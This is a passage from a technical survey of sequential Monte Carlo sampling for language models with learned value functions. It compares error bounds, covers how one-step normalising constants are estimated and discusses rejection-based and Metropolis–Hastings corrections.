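Their example repeats the two-outcome problem T times. The base model writes random bits, and each 1 doubles the weight of the text. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others. A particle's weight at each step depends only on its newest bit, so the bits of SMC's output are also independent. If A of the N particles draw a 1 at some step, their share of the total weight is 2A/(N + A). The probability that an output bit is 1 is the average of this share, which is 1/2 for N = 1 and 7/12 for N = 2.

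When A equals its mean, N/2, the share is exactly 2/3. The share rises more and more slowly as A increases, so an excess of 1s raises it by less than an equal deficit lowers it. Random variation in A therefore lowers the average share below 2/3. The variance of A/N is 1/(4N), and the average share is at least 4/(27N) below 2/3.

The error per bit is small, but it has the same direction at every step. For T = 1,000, the target has 667 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The distances below use a normal approximation.

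| Particles | Probability of a 1 | Average number of 1s | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 583 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 651 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 662 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 665 | 0.04 |

The shortfall in the number of 1s grows as T/N, while the random variation in that number grows as √T. The distance therefore grows as their ratio, √T/N, until it approaches 1. Keeping it small requires the number of particles, N, to grow at least as fast as √T, even with perfect values and C below 2.

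The value function in the paper's proof is not quite exact as defined. An exact value would equal its average over the next bit, but this one starts from a fixed number and doubles with every 1, so that average is 1.5 times the current value. Multiplying the value at length t by 1.5^(T−t) makes it exact. This factor depends only on t, so it cancels in resampling and the result still holds. With the corrected values, a 1 has weight 4/3 and a 0 has weight 2/3, so C is 4/3.

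The guided proposal would sample this target exactly with a single particle. The error arises because particles drawn from the base model share a random total weight. Golowich and colleagues also propose a variant of SMC that accepts or rejects each new step separately, which avoids the shared total.

### A sharper bound under a stricter condition

Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, had already derived an exact formula for the distribution that SMC samples. Choose a text x and force one of the N particles to follow it from beginning to end, while the other particles evolve and resample as usual. Writing E_x for the average over such seeded runs, they prove that

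μ(x)/π*(x) = E_x[Z/Ẑ].

SMC undersamples a text if its presence tends to raise Ẑ. In the two-outcome example, seeding a 1 makes Ẑ either 2 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average of Z/Ẑ is then 7/8, so SMC samples a 1 with probability 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, as found earlier.

The average of 1/Ẑ is at least 1 divided by the average of Ẑ, so an upper limit on the average Ẑ in seeded runs is enough. Suppose that V̂ is exact and the base model is the proposal. At each step the N − 1 free particles have an expected weight of 1, because an exact value equals its own average one step later. The seeded particle has weight V*(su)/V*(s), which is at most C. The expected mean weight is thus at most 1 + (C − 1)/N per step, and multiplying over the steps gives

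TV(μ, π*) ≤ 1 − (1 + (C − 1)/N)^(−T) ≤ T(C − 1)/N.

With an exact V̂, T = 100, C = 2 and a distance of 0.1, this requires about 950 particles, whereas the bound of Golowich and colleagues requires two million.

For an inexact V̂, Huggins and Roy replace C with a constant β. It bounds how much any opening can raise the expected product of later weights, at any later step, relative to the average over all openings. If V̂ is always within a factor c of V*, then β is at most c⁴C. In the same example, SMC would need about 1,800 particles with values within 10% of exact, and about 29,000 with values within a factor of 2. A single badly valued opening can make β huge, whereas χ² averages over the target's openings.

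Golowich and colleagues' upper bound falls as 1/√N and their lower bound falls as 1/N, a gap they list as an open problem. Huggins and Roy's bound also falls as 1/N where their worst-case condition holds, so the remaining gap in that case is between growth as T and growth as √T.

Huggins and Roy also give an average-case version. In the notation used here, its leading term bounds the chi-squared divergence of π* from μ by T(C(1 + χ²) − 1)/N. With C = 2 and χ² = 1, that term alone would require about 7,500 particles instead of four million. But the formula leaves out terms of order 1/N², whose constants may be very large, so it describes what happens as N goes to infinity and guarantees nothing for a particular N.

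### Accurate samples from an inaccurate Ẑ

Researchers studied the variance of Ẑ before they studied the distribution of SMC's output. If the variance of Ẑ/Z is v, the average of |Ẑ − Z|/Z is at most √v, so the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most √v/2.

This route can work well. In the random-bit problem the variance of Ẑ/Z is exactly (1 + 1/(9N))^T − 1. The following numbers of particles would bring the distance down to 0.1 at T = 100:

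| Source of the number | Particles |
|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues' bound | 1.3 million |
| Huggins and Roy's worst-case bound | 316 |
| Variance of Ẑ | 283 |
| Direct calculation of the distance | 13 |

Even the best of these bounds asks for about twenty times too many particles.

#### Classical bounds

The standard result on the variance comes from Cérou, Del Moral and Guyader (2011), in *A nonasymptotic theorem for unnormalized Feynman–Kac particle models*. It has two conditions. The step weights of any two states may differ by at most a factor δ, and after some number m of steps, the chances of reaching any given state from two different starting states may differ by at most a factor β (unrelated to the constant of Huggins and Roy). Then, for N > (T + 1)βδ^m,

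Var(Ẑ/Z) ≤ 4(T + 1)βδ^m/N.

The variance grows only linearly with the number of steps, even though Ẑ is a product of T random factors. *Stability properties of some particle filters* (2011) and *Linear Variance Bounds for Particle Approximations of Time-Homogeneous Feynman-Kac Formulae* (2011) extend this result to other models, under conditions on how a chosen function of the state drifts over time.

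The condition on m steps requires that the state after m steps depend only weakly on where the process started. This may hold for an aircraft's position, but if the state is the whole text so far, the condition fails for every m, because two different openings of the same length can never be extended to the same text.

Cérou and colleagues report that, under their conditions, the error of an average that depends only on the current state does not grow with time, while the known bound for averages over whole paths grows as T/√N. A language model's output is a whole path, and Golowich and colleagues' bound also grows as T/√N.

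*Non-asymptotic Error Bounds for Sequential MCMC Methods in Multimodal Settings* (Schweizer, 2012) studies targets that split into separate regions between which particles cannot move. SMC works there if no region has much less weight at an early step than its descendants have later. Otherwise, the region may contain no particles by the time its weight grows. In text generation, the same problem arises when V̂ is too low for an opening. Schweizer's proof bounds the squared error of an SMC average by variances, including that of Ẑ, and controls these through the largest variance at any step.

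#### When the variance is the wrong quantity

SMC can produce good samples even when Ẑ has a large variance. In the three-letter problem with exact values and 20 particles, the variance of Ẑ/Z is about 11 at T = 100 and about 5×10^10 at T = 1,000. For a fixed number of particles N, it grows exponentially with T. Yet even at T = 1,000, SMC's output is within 3×10^-7 of the target, where 3×10^-7 is the chance that a run fails. A moderate increase in N would also fix the large variance here, since N only needs to grow in proportion to T.

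Golowich and colleagues construct a case where that remedy doesn't work. For T = 100, the first step picks a rare opening with probability 2^-50 and a common one otherwise, and each opening then continues in only one way. Every text has φ = 1, so the target is the base model. V̂ is correctly 1 for the common text. For the rare text, it doubles at every step up to 2^50 at step 50, then halves at every step back to 1 at the end.

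At step 50, the rare opening has about half the probability under the intermediate target, so χ² is about 1 there and smaller at other steps. But the variance of the running estimate Ẑ_50 is at least about 2^50/N, or 10^15/N. With 1,000 particles, only about one run in 10^12 draws the rare opening. Ẑ_50 is about 10^12 in those runs and 1 in all others, so its mean is about 2.

The output distribution is still within 10^-12 of the target, because a run that never draws the rare opening returns the common text, which has nearly all of the target's probability. By the final step, step 100, the inflated value has come back down, and the variance of Ẑ/Z is at most 1. The enormous variance occurs only in the middle of the run, but a proof like Schweizer's, which needs small variances at every step, would still require on the order of 2^50 particles. Golowich and colleagues' proof avoids this because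 it uses each running estimate only to the first power, and the average of Ẑ_t is always Z_t.

Recent work on other uses of SMC also finds that estimating Z takes more computation than estimating averages. Le Fay, Chopin and Vihola (2026), in *On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers*, study samplers that move every particle with a Markov chain between resamplings. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the time the chains take to mix, their upper bounds for standard SMC are about T/ε² chain steps in total to estimate an average to within ε, and about T²/ε² to estimate Z to within a relative error of ε. The chains let particles move away from their ancestors, which a partial text can't do. Le Fay and colleagues also observe that the older variance bounds rest on strong assumptions, and that the conditions behind one related result are essentially unavailable in most practical cases.

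## What happens when one-step normalising constants must be estimated?

The guided proposal draws each next step in proportion to p(u|s)V̂(su), and a particle's weight is z(s)/V̂(s), where z(s) is the proposal's normalising constant. So far we have assumed that z(s) is known exactly. Often only an estimate, ẑ(s), is available, and a text of T steps needs T of these estimates. How much their errors distort the output depends on the size of the errors, but even more on how the algorithm uses ẑ(s).

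### When the sum is affordable

When each step is a single token, the sum that defines z(s) takes only about 50,000 extra multiplications if the network outputs V̂(su) for the whole vocabulary at once, as in the design of Zhao and colleagues.

The sum takes a lot of computation when each V̂(su) must be computed separately. V̂ may be a separate reward model that reads one text at a time, or a program that checks whether a partial database query can still be valid. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on five tasks with such programs, and checking every token was feasible in only one.

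A common shortcut is to score only the k most likely tokens and ignore the rest. If the proposal never draws an ignored token, SMC converges to the target restricted to texts without ignored tokens, instead of the full target. The total variation distance between the two is the probability that a text from the full target contains at least one ignored token. If ignored tokens have 0.1% of the target's probability at each step, the distance is about 0.10 for 100 tokens, and at 1% per step it is about 0.63.

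One can avoid this by scoring the likely tokens exactly and a random sample of the others. Each sampled token then represents its share of the remaining probability.

When the steps are sentences, the sampler draws M continuations u_1, …, u_M from the base model and averages their values:

ẑ(s) = [V̂(su_1) + … + V̂(su_M)] / M.

### The error of one estimate

The average is an unbiased estimate of z(s). Its variance depends on how unequal the continuations' values are. Let Ĉ be the largest possible ratio V̂(su)/z(s), which is the largest factor by which the guided proposal can raise the probability of a next step. For an exact value function, Ĉ equals the action-level coverage C.

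Zhu and Lu prove that if M is at least 8Ĉ log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the relative error of ẑ(s) is at most

√(8Ĉ log(4/δ) / M).

The proof uses Freedman's inequality, which bounds a sum of random terms using their variances. Since V̂(su) lies between 0 and Ĉz(s), its mean square is at most Ĉ times z(s)². The required M therefore grows in proportion to Ĉ. With an inequality that used only the range of the values, the required M would grow as Ĉ².

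For Ĉ = 2 and δ = 0.01, the smallest permitted M is 96, which guarantees only that the error is below 100%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes about 9,600 draws. This number is conservative. The relative variance of a single draw is at most Ĉ − 1 = 1, so with 9,600 draws the standard deviation of ẑ is at most about 1% of z.

Reasoning problems can be much harder than this example. Suppose that one next sentence in 1,000 contains the key idea and all the others have a value near zero. A sample of 100 sentences misses the idea 90% of the time, and ẑ is then close to zero. Otherwise, ẑ is at least ten times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is almost never close to z.

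### How the errors multiply

Without resampling, a particle's total weight contains the product of its T estimates. Suppose that the estimates are independent and unbiased, and that a single draw has relative variance σ². Each estimate then has relative variance σ²/M. The expected square of ẑ/z is 1 + σ²/M at every step, and these factors multiply, so the relative variance of the product is

(1 + σ²/M)^T − 1.

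For σ = 1 and T = 100, this gives:

| Draws per estimate, M | Relative standard deviation of one estimate | Relative standard deviation of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 117 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The product in the first row is nearly useless as an estimate. If the individual errors are roughly lognormal, its median is below 1% of the true value, and its mean is correct only because of rare, enormous values.

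The relative variance stays bounded as texts get longer if M grows in proportion to T. Independent errors partly cancel, because an estimate that is too high at one step is often followed by one that is too low.

Systematic errors don't cancel. If every estimate is too high by a fraction b, the product is too high by a factor of (1 + b)^T, which is 2.7 for b = 1% and T = 100. To keep the product accurate without relying on cancellation, each relative error must be at most about 1/T. The error of an average over M draws shrinks only as 1/√M, so M must grow as T². At T = 100 and σ = 1, that means 10,000 draws for each estimate instead of a few hundred.

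As with learned values, an error shared by all particles at a given step cancels in resampling and affects only the estimate of Z. Errors that depend on the text are more harmful because they change the particles' relative weights.

Resampling also limits the growth of independent noise. If V̂ is exact and only the estimates vary, SMC averages N noisy weights at each step, so the relative variance of its estimate of Z is (1 + σ²/(NM))^T − 1. With 32 particles and M = 10, the relative standard deviation falls from 117 to 0.6. However, SMC copies and drops some particles because of noise alone.

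### Why an unbiased weight preserves the target

SMC can use very noisy estimates of z and still converge to the correct target. Consider a sampler that extends each particle s as follows:

1. Draw M candidates u_1, …, u_M from the base model.
2. Choose one of them, u_J, with probability proportional to its value V̂(su_J).
3. Append u_J and give the particle the weight ẑ(s)/V̂(s), where ẑ(s) is the average value of the same M candidates.

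The chosen step follows the guided proposal only approximately. In the earlier two-outcome problem, where a 1 has twice the weight of a 0, a pool of two candidates yields a 1 with probability 7/12 instead of 2/3, just as two particles did. Weighting each pool by the average value of its candidates corrects this probability to 2/3.

#### The proof on an enlarged space

To prove this in general, treat the discarded candidates as part of the particle's state. Write A for everything drawn in one step, namely the M candidates and the index J. The probability of drawing A is

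Q(A|s) = p(u_1|s) × … × p(u_M|s) × V̂(su_J) / [V̂(su_1) + … + V̂(su_M)].

The weight is [V̂(su_1) + … + V̂(su_M)] / (M V̂(s)). When one multiplies Q(A|s) by the weight, the random sum cancels:

Q(A|s) × w = (1/M) × [p(u_J|s)V̂(su_J)/V̂(s)] × (the product of p(u_j|s) over the discarded candidates).

Summing this over everything except the chosen step gives p(u|s)V̂(su)/V̂(s), exactly as in SMC with a known z. This is because the probabilities of the discarded candidates sum to 1, and the M possible positions of the chosen one cancel the 1/M.

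Multiplying over all T steps and summing out every discarded candidate leaves p(x)φ(x)/V̂(∅). The sampler is therefore ordinary SMC on a larger space, and its target has π* as its marginal over text. The state includes the draws that determine the weight, so the weight is a deterministic function of the state and the earlier theorems apply. Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z for every M, and the output converges to π* as N grows, even if M stays fixed.

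With M = 1, the sampler draws one candidate and weights it by V̂(su)/V̂(s), which is SMC with the base model as proposal. As M grows, the sampler approaches SMC with the guided proposal. M affects only the variance.

#### Particles or candidates?

Huggins and Roy's formula, in which one particle is forced to follow a chosen text, also carries over to the larger space. Suppose that V̂ is exact. The free particles then have an expected weight of 1 at every step. The forced particle's pool contains the chosen step and M − 1 ordinary draws, so its expected weight is at most 1 + (C − 1)/M. The argument used earlier for the base-model proposal now gives

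TV(μ, π*) ≤ T(C − 1)/(NM),

where μ is the distribution of SMC's output. Only the total number of candidates, NM, matters. For C = 2 and T = 100, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 with 1,000 candidates per step, whether they belong to 1,000 particles or to 10 particles with 100 candidates each.

This equivalence fails when V̂ is inexact. A single particle with an unlimited pool is stepwise guided sampling. Its weight can't be compared with any other particle's, so correcting the errors in V̂ requires several particles.

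#### Properly weighted samples

*Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2015) turns the cancellation into a general condition. A randomly drawn step u and its random weight w are "properly weighted" if w is never negative and, for every function f,

E[w f(u)] = Σ p(u|s)V̂(su)f(u) / V̂(s), summed over u.

Setting f = 1 shows that w must be an unbiased estimate of z(s)/V̂(s), but unbiasedness alone is not enough. In the example with two candidates, suppose the sampler chose a step from one pool and computed the weight from a fresh, independent pool. The weight would still be unbiased, but it would be independent of the chosen step, and SMC would converge to 7/12 instead of 2/3. A fresh estimate is safe only if the chosen step follows the guided proposal exactly.

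Statisticians developed these methods for problems that don't involve text. *Particle Filters for Partially Observed Diffusions* (2007) deals with particles that move continuously and at random between measurements. The correct weight contains a transition density that usually has no usable formula, so the filter replaces the weight with a random estimate whose mean is the correct weight. Nested SMC generalises this by letting each particle run its own sampler, with M setting the precision. The inner sampler can itself be SMC, as in *High-dimensional Filtering using Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2016), which uses it to approximate the fully adapted filter, the counterpart of the guided proposal.

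*Bernoulli Race Particle Filters* (2019) instead removes the noise from resampling. The method picks a particle at random and tosses a coin whose chance of heads is proportional to the particle's true weight, repeating both steps until a toss comes up heads. Such a coin can often be simulated even when the weight can't be computed.

### Estimates that change the target

If a sampler draws from a pool of M candidates but discards the weight, raising M brings it closer to stepwise guided sampling, which has the distortion described earlier and so samples from the wrong distribution.

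Dividing by an estimate causes a subtler error, because 1/ẑ is on average larger than 1/z even though ẑ is unbiased. The ratio is about 1 + σ²/M when M is large. Suppose a developer considers the one-step average z(s) a better value than V̂(s) and uses it for the intermediate targets. With the base model as proposal, the weights become z(su)/z(s), and the sampler has to estimate both the numerator and the denominator.

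If each particle stores its estimate and reuses it in the next denominator, the estimates cancel along the text, just as the learned values do. If the sampler computes a fresh estimate for the denominator, they don't cancel, and the text's weight gains a factor of about 1 + σ²/M at every step, where σ depends on the text. For T = 100 and M = 100, a text with σ = 1 throughout is overweighted by a factor of about 2.7 relative to a text whose next steps all have equal values. Raising M to 1,000 lowers this factor to about 1.1, but adding particles doesn't reduce it.

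Biased weights are less harmful in systems that forget their past. *Bayesian model comparison with un-normalised likelihoods* (2015) proves that if the relative errors of the weights are bounded and the process forgets quickly, the errors need not accumulate. This result is only qualitative and requires strong assumptions. It offers little reassurance for text, because a partial text always keeps its opening.

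### Guided SMC with sentence-length steps

Zhu and Lu analyse the guided proposal for steps that are whole sentences. They assume that V̂ changes by at most a factor of L from one step to the next, and that z(s)/V̂(s) and its inverse are at most 1 + ε. If z were known exactly, the output would be within total variation distance d of the target for

N ≥ [(1+ε)^4 − 1] × T² × (1+ε)^(6T) / (2d).

With the base model as proposal, their condition is N ≥ L^6 T (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2d). For T = 100, L = 2, d = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the guided proposal needs 365 particles and the base model about 58,000. At ε = 0.01, they need about 800,000 and 12 million.

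The number of particles required with the guided proposal doesn't depend on L, and it falls to zero as ε does. But SMC may be unnecessary when ε is small. When ε is around d/T, the condition requires a number of particles proportional to T, although a single unweighted particle already achieves about the same accuracy. Zhu and Lu infer that guided SMC with far fewer than T particles may do no better than one particle.

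#### The cost of accurate weights

The sampler in this analysis draws each next sentence by rejection sampling, then estimates the one-step normalising constant z from M fresh draws. The proof tracks the error introduced at each step to the end of the text. It splits this error into a part proportional to the particles' deviation from their expected distribution and a squared part of order 1/N. If the weights are exact, the proportional part averages to zero.

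When the weights are estimated, Zhu and Lu bound the proportional part by its worst case. If every estimate has relative error at most ξ, each resampling step can shift the distribution by at most 2ξ/(1−ξ). Over T steps these shifts could add up to about Tξ, so ξ has to be about d/T and M about ĈT²/d², up to a logarithmic factor. The total running time is then of order εLT^5/d³, again up to logarithms.

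With the numbers above and ε = 0.001, ξ is about 0.001. To keep all the estimates within that error with 99% probability, Zhu and Lu's bound calls for about 260 million draws for each particle at each step. One text would take about ten trillion draws, compared with about six million for SMC with the base model as proposal. They conclude that sentence-level guided SMC needs fewer particles but a great deal of computation to estimate its weights.

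#### Is that accuracy necessary?

Estimating the normalising constants does not prevent convergence to the target. The algorithm estimates them by averaging fresh draws that are independent of the sentence the particle has just received. If rejection sampling succeeds, each sentence follows the guided proposal exactly. The particles are therefore properly weighted, and on the enlarged space the proportional part of the error averages to zero for any M. Failures of the rejection sampler add at most their total probability to the distance from the target, and lowering that probability increases computation by only a logarithmic factor.

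Zhu and Lu's general theorem then covers the enlarged space. Each value in the average is between V̂(s)/L and V̂(s)L, so the weight ẑ(s)/V̂(s) is between 1/L and L, even with M = 1. Its expected value, z(s)/V̂(s), still meets the Bellman condition. The proof for the base-model proposal uses only these properties, so 58,000 particles with a single draw for each weight have the same guarantee as 58,000 particles under the base model, and M no longer needs the factor of T²/d².

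This guarantee gives up the guided proposal's advantage in the number of particles, but a moderate M may recover much of it. If V̂ is exact, the formula with one forced particle bounds the effect of noise in the weights by Tσ²/(NM). With 365 particles, T = 100 and σ = 1, three draws per weight keep the bound below 0.1. The calculation doesn't cover an inexact V̂, because the noise then interacts with the Bellman error. Still, it suggests that most of the 260 million draws protect against a coordinated error that independent estimates don't make.

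Zhu and Lu use the enlarged-space argument for a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which repeatedly proposes whole texts and accepts or rejects each one, but they do not apply it to SMC.

### Estimating z from rejected tokens

When the value function is a yes-or-no check, a sampler can get an unbiased weight with little extra computation. As with token masking, z(s) is then the total probability the base model gives to permitted next tokens. Lipkin and colleagues start from simple rejection sampling, which draws tokens from the base model until one passes the check. The accepted token follows the guided proposal exactly, and the number of rejections helps estimate z(s).

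The estimate of z given by 1 divided by the number of draws needed to find a permitted token is biased, even though that number averages 1/z. For z = 0.1, the estimate averages 0.256, more than twice the true value. The error would favour texts that are hard to continue.

Lipkin and colleagues correct this by running the loop a second time. The sampler keeps the first accepted token, uses the second loop only for counting, and sets ẑ = 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of rejections in both loops. The probability of n rejections before the second success is (n + 1)z²(1 − z)^n. The factor n + 1 cancels in the expected value of ẑ, leaving the sum of z²(1 − z)^n over all n, which equals z. More counting loops would reduce the variance, but one is enough for an unbiased weight.

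The same method extends to graded values and sentence-length steps if V̂ can rise by at most a known factor L per step. The sampler accepts a candidate u with probability V̂(su)/(L V̂(s)), runs two loops, and gives the particle weight L/(n + 1). This takes at most 2L(1+ε) draws on average, or about four for L = 2. With an exact V̂ and T = 100, about 390 particles would keep the effect of the noise below 0.1.

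#### Never drawing the same rejected token twice

For tokens, the base model's probabilities are known, and the sampler can save further checks by removing each rejected token from the vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues call the resulting method adaptive weighted rejection sampling. Removing tokens changes the counts, so the estimate becomes

ẑ = (1 − ψ)/(n + 1),

where ψ is the total base-model probability of the tokens rejected in the first loop. The second loop continues with the reduced vocabulary.

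We can check this on the three-letter problem, where c is forbidden and z = 2/3. With probability 4/9 both loops accept their first draws, and ẑ is 1. With probability 2/9 only the second loop draws c, and ẑ is 1/2. With probability 1/3 the first loop draws c, so ψ = 1/3 and ẑ is 1/3. The average is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, which equals z. Lipkin and colleagues prove the general case by the enlarged-space argument, with the rejected tokens as the extra variables.

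If the permitted tokens have total probability z, a forbidden token with probability r is drawn before the first permitted one with probability r/(r + z). It therefore adds much to the expected number of checks in adaptive rejection sampling only if r is large compared with z. If z = 0.01 and two forbidden tokens share the other 99%, simple rejection sampling needs 100 checks on average to find a permitted token, and the adaptive version needs about 3. If the 99% were spread evenly over 10,000 forbidden tokens, the adaptive version would need about 99 checks, almost as many as simple rejection sampling.

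#### Measured costs

The method suits language models because they usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens. In a test on strings that had to match complex patterns, the sampler typically checked only two or three tokens per step, and its two loops require at least two. This was the only task where Lipkin and colleagues could also check the whole vocabulary, which took 6.91 seconds per string. Adaptive rejection without weights took 0.13 seconds and was about equally accurate.

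Using weights and several particles requires more computation. The table compares one unweighted particle with five weighted particles under SMC, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Unweighted: score | Unweighted: seconds | Weighted SMC: score | Weighted SMC: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 1.07 | 0.608 | 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 3.78 | 0.903 | 10.51 |
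| Inferring a planner's goal | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.528 | 2.62 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.568 | 0.58 | 0.568 | 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.13 | 0.990 | 0.36 |

The weighted sampler took 2.6 to 5 times as long. It brought a large gain in goal inference and a clear gain for JSON, but none for molecules or patterns. Lipkin and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to the checks in those two tasks. These checks permit a partial text only if it has a valid completion, so the unweighted sampler can't reach a dead end.

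The comparison is less one-sided with SMC that draws each token from the base model and checks it only afterwards. With ten particles, that sampler took 2.89 seconds per database query and scored 0.596. The five-particle guided version took nearly twice as long, and the difference in score was within the margin of error. For goal inference, the guided version was faster (2.62 seconds against 3.20) and more accurate (0.528 against 0.479), although those confidence intervals also overlap.

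## Can other samplers correct the errors at lower cost?

Adding particles reduces the error of plain SMC slowly. In the random-bit problem, where every 1 doubles a text's weight, cutting the total variation distance tenfold takes ten times as many particles. Four other samplers use the same learned value V̂ but correct its errors differently. One restarts whole SMC runs, another rejects single steps, a third compares finished texts, and the fourth deletes steps already written.

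### Accepting or restarting a whole SMC run

Weighting each run by its estimate Ẑ would remove SMC's bias, and Golowich and colleagues achieve the same effect with an outer loop. Their sampler runs SMC to the end and returns the output with probability Ẑ/B, where B is a fixed cap. Otherwise it discards the run and starts again.

Let ν(x) be the probability that a particular run outputs x. One round of the loop returns x with probability E[Ẑν(x)]/B. The proof that Ẑ is unbiased also gave E[Ẑν(x)] = Zπ*(x), so this probability is Zπ*(x)/B. It is proportional to π*(x), so the returned texts follow the target exactly for any number of particles, as long as Ẑ never exceeds B.

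The earlier two-outcome problem, in which two particles output a 1 with probability 7/12 instead of 2/3, shows the cancellation. Ẑ is 1, 1.5 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With B = 2, the loop accepts these runs with probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 1. A round then returns a 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 and a 0 with probability 1/4, which is the correct ratio of two to one.

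With a single particle and the base model as proposal, Ẑ is φ(x), and the loop is ordinary rejection sampling. Adding particles makes Ẑ vary less, so the cap can be much closer to Z and the sampler discards far fewer runs.

#### Choosing the cap

If V̂ is always within a factor c of the exact value V*, one can set B = 2cV̂(∅). This cap is at least 2Z, and a round succeeds with probability at least about 1/(2c²). Golowich and colleagues prove that the output is within distance d of the target when N is of order c⁴C²T log(cT/d), where C is the action-level coverage. This N grows only logarithmically in 1/d.

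In the random-bit problem with T = 1,000 and exact values, plain SMC with 4,000 particles is at distance 0.001 from the target. If the logarithm of Ẑ is roughly normal, adding the loop with B = 2Z reduces the distance to about 0.000001. The loop takes two runs on average, whereas plain SMC would need several million particles to get that close.

With only 32 particles, Ẑ would vary so much that the cap would cut off about half of the total weight, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The loop can also waste runs when Ẑ is inaccurate but the samples are good. In the three-letter problem with T = 1,000 and 20 particles, plain SMC is almost exact even though Ẑ has an enormous variance. The loop would discard about 99 of every 100 runs and make the samples barely more accurate.

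A variant with the guided proposal needs fewer particles when V̂ is good. If V̂ is within a factor 1+ε of V*, the required N is proportional to Tε², up to logarithmic factors, so very few particles are enough when ε is about 1/√T. This variant assumes the sampler can list all possible next steps. To set its cap, one can run the sampler once just to estimate Z, then double that estimate.

### Rejecting individual steps

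To avoid the shared random total that biases plain SMC even when V̂ is exact, Golowich and colleagues propose a sampler they call SMC with rejection sampling. At each step it fills N places, one at a time, as follows:

1. Pick one of the current particles, s, uniformly at random.
2. Draw a next step u from the base model.
3. Put su in the new set with probability V̂(su)/(L V̂(s)), where L is the largest factor by which V̂ can rise in one step. If this fails, go back to step 1 and pick a particle again.

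An attempt from s succeeds with probability z(s)/(L V̂(s)). Particles therefore survive in proportion to z(s)/V̂(s), which is the correct weight for the guided proposal. If s survives, its next step is u with probability p(u|s)V̂(su)/z(s), which is the guided proposal. The sampler therefore runs guided SMC with exact weights, without computing or estimating z(s). The Bernoulli race filter uses a similar trick.

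The guarantee is

TV ≤ (√χ²_1 + … + √χ²_T)/√N,

with χ²_t as in the bound for plain SMC. That bound's extra term, T√(C/N), disappears because of a change in the martingale that tracks Ẑ through a run. Its revisions now depend on how much V*/V̂ varies between the new particles, and with exact values this ratio is always 1.

With exact values, one particle is therefore enough, and the method reduces to stepwise guided sampling. In the random-bit problem with T = 100, each attempt succeeds with probability 3/4 on average, so an exact sample takes about 133 draws. Plain SMC needs 13 particles, or 1,300 draws, to get within distance 0.1 of the target.

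When V̂ is inexact, the advantage depends on the size of χ². If every χ²_t is 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 with 100 particles. At χ² = 1, the same guarantee requires a million particles, and the expected number of draws is of order LNT. The sampler also requires a value for L. If that value is too low, some acceptance probabilities would have to exceed 1, so the steps no longer follow the guided proposal. A value that is too high wastes draws.

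#### A limit on particle methods

Golowich and colleagues prove that if V̂ is wrong by a constant factor, no fixed number of particles is enough for every text length. Their result covers any method that keeps at most N partial texts at each step and chooses them without using the values of longer texts. Even if C is 2 and V̂ is wrong by at most a factor of e³ (about 20), such a method needs more than log T/(4 log log T) particles to come within distance 1/3 of the target on sufficiently long texts.

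The proof extends the earlier example of values that lag behind the text. V̂ now reflects whether a letter was a good choice only many steps later. If all the particles guess the same letter, they may all be wrong. If they split between the two letters, each group has fewer particles for the guesses made before V̂ reflects the first one, and the same problem recurs among those guesses on a smaller scale.

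The limit grows so slowly that the formula gives only 1.3 when T is one million. It rules out a constant number of particles in principle but is little help in estimating how many a real system needs.

### Comparing whole texts

Metropolis–Hastings is a general method for correcting a sampler that draws from the wrong distribution. It keeps a current text x, proposes a new text y, and either moves to y or stays at x. Zhu and Lu apply it to complete texts generated by stepwise guided sampling.

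The sampler chooses each step of a proposed text from a pool of M candidates, as in the earlier version of SMC with estimated weights, and records the pool's average value as ẑ. For a text with prefixes s_0, s_1, …, s_T, define

W(x) = [ẑ(s_0) × ẑ(s_1) × … × ẑ(s_(T−1))] / [V̂(s_1) × … × V̂(s_(T−1))].

The sampler moves from x to y with probability

min(1, W(y)/W(x)).

Up to a constant, W is the total weight that guided SMC would give the text. A low W means that stepwise guided sampling produces the text too often, so the chain tends to reject it or soon leave it. Because ẑ comes from the same candidates as the chosen step, the ratio is exact on the enlarged space described earlier. The chain therefore converges to the correct distribution for any M, and M affects only how fast.

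#### How often the chain accepts a proposal

In the three-letter problem, suppose V̂ is 10% too high for every unfinished string that ends in a, and z is known exactly. Each a before the last letter then divides W by 1.1. The chain always accepts a proposal with fewer a's in those positions than the current text. If the proposal has five more, the chain accepts it with probability 1.1^(−5), or 62%.

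This correction works well until the texts become long. By a normal approximation, once the chain has settled, it accepts about 74% of proposals at T = 100, 29% at T = 1,000 and 0.08% at T = 10,000. The rate falls because the method compares whole texts, in which the errors have multiplied over all T steps.

Zhu and Lu therefore assume a Bellman error of order 1/T. If z is exact and the Bellman error is at most ε, each iteration multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 − (1+ε)^(−2(T−1)). At T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that factor is 0.18, so three iterations reduce the distance at least 170-fold. Raising ε to 0.01 raises the factor to 0.86, and a hundredfold reduction may then take up to 31 iterations.

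When z is estimated, their proof uses M of order LT² to keep the relative error of every ẑ within order 1/T. The total time is then of order LT³ log(1/d), up to logarithms. The guarantee holds unless some estimate is badly wrong, which has a small probability. M could probably be smaller in practice, because independent errors partly cancel along a text.

#### Estimating the ratio separately

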